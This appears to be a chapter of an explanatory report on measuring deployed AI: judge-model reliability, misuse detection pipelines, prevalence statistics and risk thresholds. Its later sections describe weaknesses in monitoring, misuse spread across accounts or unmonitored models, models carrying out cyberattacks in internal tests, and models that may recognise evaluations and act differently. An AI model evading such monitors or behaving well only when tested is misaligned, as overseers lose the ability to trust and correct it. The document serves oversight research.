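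An old human sample causes a different problem. Suppose the office reuses its 1,000 graded answers two months later, when the true error rate has risen to 10% but the judge's error rates have not changed. The judge now flags 10.5% of answers. Subtracting the old gap of two points gives 8.5%, which is too low, while the error-rate correction gives 10%. Lee and colleagues recommend the error-rate correction for this reason. It would suit an office that can run a large grading exercise only occasionally, if the judge's error rates stay the same. With a fresh random sample every week, the prediction-powered estimate is the better choice.

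### How far judges agree with people

According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an early study found that strong judge models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, but later work shows that agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human graders. A consistent judge isn't necessarily right. In one study the paper cites, two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

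Judges seem to do better when the criterion is concrete. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares three judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges largely agreed with the people on the criteria about causes and useful next steps. But on brevity, the judges passed about 90% of the explanations, while the people passed 58%. The test is small, but it gives the office another reason to define "materially wrong".

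The direction of the error also depends on the judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. With one set of instructions, Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false alarm. ChatGPT had more false alarms than misses. These ratios partly reflect how many violations the test contained, so the office couldn't use them in the formula. But they show that it can't assume judges in general are too lenient or too strict.

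People sometimes disagree on the right answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the marking rules left interpretation open, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while the models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading. So if a benefit rule is ambiguous, near-unanimous agreement among model judges doesn't prove that only one answer is correct. The office should ask the agency which reading applies and add the reply to the rubric.

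Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked eight judges to choose the better of two answers and then swapped the order. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. The office can avoid this problem by having the judge grade one answer at a time. The effect of length is harder to remove. When Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, their measure of the resulting bias was 0.547 for the weakest judge and still about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. If the supplier made the assistant wordier, the assistant's judged error rate could fall without any gain for claimants.

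### Mistakes that the judge shares with the assistant

A judge model is least useful where it would have made the same mistake as the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own provider.

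Suppose the judge, like the assistant, relies on the old income limit. Of a day's 100,000 answers, 2,000 contain ordinary errors and another 4,000 are wrong because of the old limit. The judge catches 80% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of those caused by the old limit, and it wrongly flags 3% of the correct answers. It flags 4,820 answers in total, or 4.8%, compared with 4.5% without the new fault. If the office uses the judge's error rates from before the rule changed, it will estimate that 2.4% of the answers are wrong, when 6% are. A fresh sample of 1,000 answers graded by people would contain about 60 errors instead of the usual 20.

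Using more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs that 100 people had also judged. The models tended to get the same items wrong, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. The smallest judge that Yang and colleagues tested was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even language models and judges of another type made correlated errors, including in their more capable versions.

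A judge's error rates can also change when the assistant's model changes. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected result put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The uncorrected verdicts put Gemma only 13 points behind. A prediction-powered estimate with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points. If the supplier replaces the model behind the benefits assistant, the office should therefore measure the judge's errors again before deciding whether the new version is better.

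### When the judge itself changes

Providers also update the models that serve as judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma may have been stricter, but on the larger set of proposals the difference could have been due to chance.

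The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each score, so someone who read only its explanations might not have noticed that the scores had become almost useless. The same version could still distinguish good code from bad when reviewing it, so the office can't rely on a judge's record at some other task.

Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 checks before a new judge replaces an old one. Evaluators first look at whether the new judge's scores still vary. If they don't, the new judge should not be used. If the scores vary but rank the cases differently, evaluators need to grade the old cases again. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, they can adjust for the shift. A newer judge may not be more accurate. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between successive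 MiniMax releases.

A provider may also change a model without announcing it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends validating judges continually for this reason. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and regularly having the current judge grade some of them. The answers and the human grades never change, so a lasting shift in the results must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. The office would have to store the rules that applied when people graded each answer and give those rules to the judge. Otherwise, a change in the law would look like a change in the judge.

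It is uncertain how often judges change silently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. The results refuted the hypothesis of silent drift, although one judge failed the check because its provider had withdrawn access. This is reassuring for that period, but an office that runs a judge for years will need to keep checking.

### Dividing the work between judges and people

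Since the office needs human grades anyway, it could average them and do without the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise result than the same number of human grades used alone. The judge helps most when about half of the answers are wrong and least when errors are rare. By their formula, if 2% of answers are wrong, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must grade more than 98% of each correctly to improve on human grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, did better than human grading alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

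The tuned prediction-powered estimate makes better use of an imperfect judge, but the gain is modest. In the example above, the judge's 50,000 verdicts reduced the margin of error by as much as 600 more human grades would have, which would save caseworkers about 20 hours at two minutes an answer. A better judge saves more time and can also make an alarm based on such estimates go off sooner. In a simulation in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, the average alarm came after 461 steps with the strongest judge and 528 with the weakest.

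The stronger reason to use a judge is that it can check every answer and flag the ones caseworkers should read. With a sensitivity of 80%, a false-positive rate of 3% and a true error rate of 3.9%, about half of the flagged answers are wrong. A caseworker who reads 200 of them will find about 104 errors, compared with about eight in 200 answers chosen at random. The office can then contact those claimants and look for a common cause, which an overall error rate wouldn't reveal.

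Caseworkers should still read the random sample, because the flagged answers would almost never include mistakes that the judge shares with the assistant. They should record the sample's results separately, because mixing in the flagged answers without adjusting for how they were chosen would make the assistant look far worse than it is.

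## Measuring misuse

A man asks the benefits assistant which details a tenancy agreement must contain, because he wants to claim rent for a flat that doesn't exist. The assistant lists them accurately. A caseworker grading the answer against the current rules would mark it correct, so the office's error rate would not show that the assistant had helped with fraud.

Misuse is using a system for a purpose that its provider or the law forbids. The table compares misuse with other events that the office could find in the same logs.

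| Event | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone gets help with a fraudulent claim | The user pursues a forbidden end, with the system as the tool |
| Error | The assistant gives an honest claimant an outdated income limit | The user's end is legitimate, but the answer is wrong |
| Harmless use outside the intended purpose | A claimant asks for help with a birthday greeting | Neither the office nor the law forbids it |
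| Attack on the system | Someone tries to extract other claimants' records | The system or its data is the target |

One event can belong in two rows. A thief who steals access to a model and uses it to write fraudulent emails has committed both an attack and misuse. Rao and colleagues group both under security monitoring, but the office could not tell from a combined count whether to repair a weakness in the assistant or to look for dishonest claims.

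The definition depends on rules, which can miss harmful uses and forbid lawful ones. The landlords who demanded printouts of the assistant's answers did harm, but no rule forbade this at first. Anthropic forbids people to use Claude for political campaigning, which is lawful, and most of the election-related activity it removed in the months before the 2024 US elections was ordinary campaign work. Two providers with different rules could therefore report very different amounts of misuse even if their users behaved identically. The EU AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader because it can include honest mistakes, such as a claimant asking about a benefit the assistant doesn't cover.

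An office can't count misuse until it decides what to look for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

The office should also count attempts separately from successes. If 100 people ask for help with fraud and the assistant refuses 90, there were 100 attempts and ten successes. The number of attempts depends mostly on who uses the assistant, so the office can more easily hold a supplier to a condition about the share that succeeds, which depends mostly on the assistant and its safeguards.

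### The same request from a defender and a criminal

Suppose a bank's fraud team asks a chatbot for a realistic email that impersonates the bank, to use in staff training. A fraudster types the same words and sends the result to customers. Only the fraudster's request is misuse, but a classifier that reads just the text must give both requests the same score, however good it is. If 95 of every 100 such requests come from people like the fraud team, blocking them all frustrates 95 honest users to hinder five criminals.

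OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text, modifying code or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on their context. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls into this zone. In the report's cyber cases, its models refused openly malicious requests, and most of the other requests looked harmless on their own. The company therefore studies patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request in isolation.

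The decisive evidence of misuse may come from outside the conversation. In one of those cases, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages (fraudulent messages meant to steal log-in details). Reading the account's requests would not have revealed this link. In another, OpenAI could not verify what the account's operator did outside its platform. Whether a request was misuse often depends on what the user did next, which the provider may never learn.

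Reviewers should be able to record a case as undetermined, because having to choose yes or no each time makes their total look more exact than it is. If they examine 100 suspicious conversations, confirm 40 as misuse, clear 25 and can't decide on 35, the true number of misuse cases is between 40 and 75.

### Harm that no single conversation shows

A request to click a button on a web page could come from a developer testing the page or from a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers by faking interest in their ads. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain why Anthropic could not rely only on classifiers that judge one interaction at a time. The fraud consists of thousands of clicks that are each harmless on their own.

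Anthropic used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations, to find many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). No single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy, but investigators looked at the accounts together, concluded that they were coordinating abuse, and removed them. OpenAI likewise banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts, each of which seemed to work on one narrow technical task.

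The unit of counting matters when misuse is spread across many conversations or accounts. Suppose 200 linked accounts hold 50 conversations each to produce spam. The provider could truthfully report 10,000 conversations, 200 accounts or one operation. Reviewers who judged each conversation separately might report nothing.

The person misusing an account may not be its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A simple count of misusing accounts would have counted the company as a misuser, although it was a victim.

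### From automated screening to a human decision

Providers usually look for misuse in stages, each slower and more careful than the one before:

1. An automated screen checks every conversation. It has to be cheap, so it is often a small classifier.
2. A more capable model, or a different kind of test, looks more closely at the conversations that the screen flags.
3. The provider reviews the whole account, and sometimes related accounts, for a pattern.
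4. A trained person decides whether to do nothing, warn the user, close the account or report a crime. The user may be able to appeal.

Sumers and colleagues describe the system that Anthropic built when it first let Claude operate a computer. One model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens. The system then combines hundreds of these summaries into a report on one user's activity. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions so that a reviewer can check them. Staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide about harm. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of all misuse that the system finds.

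The instructions also tell the model to flag plainly harmful behaviour that isn't on its list. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover. The benefits office needs a similar open-ended reading to catch harms that nobody foresaw.

Some cases enter the process later because somebody outside the provider noticed them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from its detection tools and enforcement team, from intelligence partners and from public sources. Outside tips are valuable, but the cases they bring in provide little evidence of how well the automated screen works.

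A human decides whether to act against an account, which helps protect innocent users. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic takes no automatic action against accounts solely because Clio has put their conversations in a suspicious group, since some users in the group may have broken no rule.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose people hold a million conversations with a chatbot, of which 100 are misuse. A screen with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 95 of the 100 cases. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which is 9,999, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be misuse.

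The flagged conversations then go through a second check with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. If its mistakes are independent of the screen's, the result is as follows.

| Stage | Cases of misuse | Harmless conversations | Share that are misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the screen | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged again by the second check | about 85 | about 200 | 30% |

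The second check misses about ten more true cases, but it makes human review practical. At five minutes per conversation, reviewers would need about 840 hours to read everything the screen flagged, but only 24 hours to read what remains after the second check. Even then, about 70% of the users whose conversations remain have done nothing wrong, so a provider that closed accounts automatically at this point would mostly punish innocent users.

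OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of the flags in the example to be correct without a second check, the screen's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

The calculation depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes. If it wrongly confirms 30% of the harmless flagged conversations instead of 2%, about 3,000 of them remain, and fewer than 3% of the remaining flags are correct. A provider should therefore measure the second check's false-positive rate on conversations the first check has already flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary conversations will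 probably be too low.

Reviewing whole accounts can help for the same reason a second check does. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and the 100 cases of misuse come from 20 of those accounts, with five cases each. The provider reviews every account with at least three flags. If false alarms occur at random, about one in 1,000 innocent accounts will have that many, or about 50 accounts. Nearly all of the 20 misusing accounts will too, so they make up about 29% of the accounts reviewed.

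False alarms, however, cluster around certain topics. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Someone who plays every week could be flagged repeatedly over a year. Suppose 500 innocent accounts belong to people whose usual topic is wrongly flagged 30% of the time, while the rate for everyone else is 0.7%. The overall false-positive rate is still about 1%, but roughly 500 innocent accounts now reach three flags, and only 4% of the accounts under review belong to people misusing the chatbot.

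Tamkin and colleagues found these mistakes by having a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared the average rating for each group of similar conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with many flags but low ratings suggested false alarms, and groups with few flags but high ratings suggested missed cases. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes. The comparison treated the model's ratings as the truth, so it would not reveal a mistake that the model and the classifiers shared.

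### Cases detected, accounts banned and true prevalence

Published reports on misuse contain numbers that readers can easily confuse. The number of cases detected includes only those the provider found. The number of accounts banned includes every ban, though some may have been for reasons other than misuse. Neither number shows what share of conversations or users involve misuse.

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The table combines three editions of its Transparency Hub: Anthropic (2025) from February, Anthropic (2025) from August, and Anthropic (2026) from January.

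| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025. Misuse may have increased, but Anthropic may also have had more users or better detection. The reasons for a ban may have changed as well. The August edition mentions only violations of the usage policy, while the January edition also lists breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. Someone could be banned for using Claude for homework in an unsupported country, which most people wouldn't call misuse.

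Appeals don't measure wrongful bans very well. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned about 3 bans for every 100 appeals, but there were fewer than 4 appeals for every 100 bans. If 5% of the bans had been mistaken, 72,500 users would have wrongly lost their accounts, more than the total number of appeals.

A change in detection method can affect the number of child-safety reports a company makes. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, it describes comparing uploads with a list of known abuse images. For the second, it also mentions classifiers, which can recognise images that aren't on any list. Better detection may therefore account for much of the eightfold rise, but the totals aren't enough to determine how much.

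The number of detected cases is roughly the true number multiplied by the sensitivity of the whole detection process. A provider that detects 85 cases may have found 85% of 100 or 10% of 850. If it doubles its sensitivity, it will report twice as many cases even if its users behave as before.

Case reports are even less suitable for estimating prevalence, because investigators choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and areas including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The company says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. None involved its Fable or Mythos-class models except one, which concerned illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission). This is consistent with strong safeguards on those models, but a selection of notable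 cases can't establish how often people misuse each model.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Outside tips influence which networks a company finds. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a group in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Adding different companies' totals can also count the same people twice. OpenAI linked one influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

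Percentages from such reports need a clear denominator. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic had banned all 832 for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, so the percentage does not apply to Claude's users as a whole or even to all banned accounts, of which there were about 2.1 million in 2025.

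OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. This ratio doesn't show how common either use is. OpenAI also probably recognises honest users more easily than scammers, because someone who asks whether a message is a scam has no reason to hide their purpose.

### What a random sample can show

Random sampling can estimate how common violations are because every conversation has a known chance of selection, whether or not it looks suspicious. If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find that 100 break a rule, the estimated rate is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. The method works well for common violations, such as low-grade spam.

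Random sampling works badly for measuring rare misuse. If 100 in a million conversations are misuse, a random sample of 10,000 contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers who find no cases among *n* random conversations can be 95% confident only that the prevalence is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 conversations, that limit is 300 in a million, three times the true figure. To estimate the true figure to within about a fifth, they would have to read about half of the million conversations.

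The provider can save effort by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation and confirm 95 cases of misuse, then read a random 10,000 of the roughly 990,000 unflagged conversations and find none. They can be confident that the screen missed fewer than about 300 cases, which puts the true total between 95 and almost 400 and the screen's sensitivity between 24% and 100%. A provider that advertises a sensitivity of 95% has probably measured it on a labelled test set, and sensitivity may be much lower on real conversations.

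The formula for correcting detector errors works tolerably for the assistant's wrong answers but is little help for measuring misuse. The screen flags 1.01% of conversations, so if its false-positive rate were 0.99% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate of prevalence would double.

Reviewers who sample single conversations will miss harm that appears only across several conversations. They could instead sample accounts and read each one's recent history. This takes longer and intrudes more on users' privacy, so the rules on access become more important.

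### OpenAI's estimates of people in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These conversations aren't misuse, but they are also rare, and measuring their prevalence poses much the same problem.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
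| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Each estimate is a share of users or messages, whereas a count of bans or cases has no denominator. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, so the choice of unit again makes a large difference. For suicide, the definitions also differ, since the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

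OpenAI warns that small differences in how such rare events are measured can greatly change the figures. If a detector wrongly flagged just one harmless message in 5,000, a true share of 0.03% would appear as about 0.05%. OpenAI gives no margins of error with its estimates and says that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and tools will change. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether the model's responses in these conversations were desirable.

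A single message may also reveal too little. In a 2026 post about recognising context, OpenAI says some risks become clear only over time, from subtle signs spread across several messages. OpenAI may test similar methods for biology and cyber safety. Misuse could be harder to detect than distress, because someone planning a crime has more reason to hide their intentions than most distressed people have to hide their feelings.

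### Clio and the search for unexpected patterns

Clio groups conversations by topic, so analysts do not have to describe kinds of misuse in advance, as they do for a screen. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups the summaries by meaning. A model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad group such as "writing" to a narrower one such as the mass production of web pages. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

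Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort topics, but the test did not measure how much misuse Clio finds.

For general research, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes descriptions that contain private information. Anthropic switches off both protections when it investigates misuse, because it has to trace a suspicious group back to particular accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. Besides the keyword network, Anthropic found accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. It also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, when nobody could list all the possible abuses in advance.

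Clio can't determine what a user intends, and finding nothing suspicious doesn't prove that there is no misuse. It depends on many similar conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. If 100 in a million conversations are misuse, a sample of 250,000 contains about 25 cases. Clio will scatter these among thousands of harmless groups unless they resemble one another. It is therefore better at discovering a new kind of misuse than at measuring how common misuse is.

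In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside institutions used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to run their own studies. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's appendix. None included customers on Team or Enterprise plans or those who connect their own software to the model, so the results can't show how people misuse Claude inside a company's own product.

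Anthropic reported that the pilot's privacy auditors could not identify any users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that Clio protects privacy adequately. They ran their own copy of Clio and extracted private details of artificial users from it.

### Misuse that the provider cannot see

Some organisations don't look for misuse at all. Rao and colleagues list "minimal tracking of terms of service violations" as a gap. One workshop participant said many organisations don't check whether people have adapted their models to produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. The study also cites research that found little public information on how developers respond when users break their rules. The workshops can't show how common it is for organisations not to look, but a provider that has published no cases of misuse may not have looked for any.

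Other misuse happens where the provider has no records. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer doesn't see those conversations and has no user accounts to close. A participant told NIST that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers could monitor its own service, but its figures would exclude everyone who runs the model privately.

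People also combine AI systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models, so each provider may see only a harmless-looking part of an operation. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write covert political posts. OpenAI banned the accounts. The Chinese strategy it had described in February relied instead on Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, and if these people had followed it, OpenAI would have had no conversations to examine.

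A fall in detected misuse is ambiguous. If a provider's cases drop from 100 a month to 60, its safeguards may have discouraged the people behind the other 40 cases, or those people may have moved to a model that nobody monitors. The provider can't tell from its own logs which happened.

Evidence from where the harm occurs can fill part of the gap. The benefits office could count the forged tenancy agreements that its investigators find each month, regardless of which model, if any, helped write them. The count will miss some forgeries, and investigators often won't know whether the forger used AI. But if the count rises while detected misuse of the assistant falls, the office has good reason not to credit its safeguards with reducing fraud.

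## Thresholds for rare and severe harm

The benefits office can judge its safeguards partly by counting forged tenancy agreements, because each forgery does limited damage and there will be more next month. An AI laboratory that fears its model could help somebody shut down a hospital's computers can't wait to count cases, because patients may die in the first one. It has to decide beforehand how dangerous it will allow the model to become and how well the safeguards must work.

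### Capability, risk and two kinds of indicator

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without expert help. A risk threshold, or risk tolerance, is the amount of expected harm that a provider will accept. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define expected harm as the sum, over all possible outcomes, of

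probability of the outcome × magnitude of its harm.

Expected harm depends on more than a model's capability. Banerjee and Raju point out that the same system can carry different levels of risk in different settings. A model that could attack a hospital has low expected harm on a computer that three trusted researchers use, and much higher expected harm on a public website.

To apply either threshold, the provider needs measurable indicators. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, and a key control indicator is a sign that a safeguard works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the organisation SaferAI, links the two with a rule that if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator has to meet a threshold too. A provider that can't achieve this should pause development or deployment until it can.

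Suppose the laboratory accepts at most one expected death a year from hospital attacks that its model assists. It estimates that people will make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get such help, that each attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting down a hospital network, and that a shutdown would cause 50 deaths. If the safeguards stop 98% of attempts, 20 get past, and the expected number of deaths a year is 20 × 0.001 × 50, or one. The laboratory might therefore require them to stop 99%, to leave a margin for error.

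| Notion | In the example | Can live data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can break into a well-defended practice network unaided | Only in one direction: a user's success would show that the model has crossed it, but the lack of one doesn't show that it hasn't |
| Risk threshold | One expected death a year | No, the laboratory has to infer expected harm from its estimates |
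| Key risk indicator | The model solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises | Not this one, which is a laboratory test; a count of accounts that seem to be preparing attacks would be a live indicator |
| Key control indicator | The safeguards stop 99% of attempts | Yes, if staff send test attempts through the live system |

The least certain figure is the 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt succeeds. If a more capable model raised it to 1 in 100, the safeguards would have to stop 99.8% of attempts to keep expected deaths at one. The laboratory should be able to detect such a change through the hacking exercises, but no formula converts a score of 20% into a chance of 1 in 1,000, so somebody has to argue for the connection.

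A model's abilities can also exceed the range that a risk indicator can measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find a ceiling on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish a ceiling. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

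### Why a record without disasters proves little

The 95% limit of about 3/*n* on the prevalence of misuse, for reviewers who find none in *n* random conversations, comes from a short calculation. If an event occurs in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases contain none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

This chance falls to 5% when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would therefore have been a more than 95% chance of at least one event.

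To support a claim that an event happens less than once in a million cases, staff must check about three million cases and find no events. The benefits assistant gives that many answers in 30 days, but caseworkers would need 100,000 hours to read them at two minutes each. If they found one event, the upper limit on the event rate would rise from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases checked. They would then need to check about 4.7 million cases in total, with no further events.

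These figures hold only if the monitoring catches every event. If it catches only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), so the limit doubles to 6/*n* when the monitoring catches half of all events. The table gives the number of cases that staff must check without finding an event.

| Rate to support | Monitoring catches all events | Half | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
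| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 3 million |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |

Staff also have to know which column applies. This may be hard for a very rare event, because they would normally measure sensitivity on true cases and may not have any.

The lack of independence between conversations is an even bigger problem. Even a million conversations with ordinary users provide little evidence about what a determined criminal group would do. For a disaster that depends on one such group, it may be better to count years than conversations. To support a claim that the rate is below one disaster in 1,000 years, the laboratory would need 3,000 years without one, but it replaces its models every few months. Two months after METR published its tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic already had two successors to the model in house.

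### Substitutes for counting harm

Disasters are too rare for the laboratory to count, so it has to count something more common. Each substitute depends on an assumption that the count can't confirm.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A laboratory can estimate the risk of disaster by counting near misses if the two have the same causes and occur in a fairly steady ratio. If there were one disaster for every 500 near misses, ten near misses a year would imply a disaster about every 50 years. But the laboratory can't work out this ratio before it has had any disasters. It might also reduce the count by fixing the most frequent and least dangerous kind of near miss, which would leave the risk almost unchanged.

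Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" because its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These incidents were near misses rather than catastrophes, but they showed that models could get into real systems without anyone intending it.

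The laboratory can also count the earlier steps on the way to harm. For example, 400 accounts a year might ask suspicious questions about hospital systems, 20 of them might go on to seek help with an attack, and one might obtain something usable. Investigating from the second step instead of the last gives the laboratory 20 cases to study rather than one, and more time to act. This works only if attackers take these steps where the laboratory can see them. Someone who takes the first two with another company's model will appear only at the third, if at all.

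Safeguard tests need hundreds of attempts instead of millions, because the laboratory makes the attempts itself instead of waiting for criminals to make them. If testers make 300 attempts to get forbidden help and the safeguards stop all of them, the same 3/*n* limit supports a failure rate below 1%.

Using test results to estimate how often safeguards will fail in deployment assumes that the test attempts are as hard to stop as real ones. Criminals don't choose their attempts at random, and once they find one that works, they can repeat and share it. Safeguards may also fail together. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of attempts will let through one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one in 100 if the same attempts defeat both. The laboratory should therefore test them in combination.

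Testing for misalignment relies on the premise that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it appears.

A safeguard also has to be running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and that it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the same document, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

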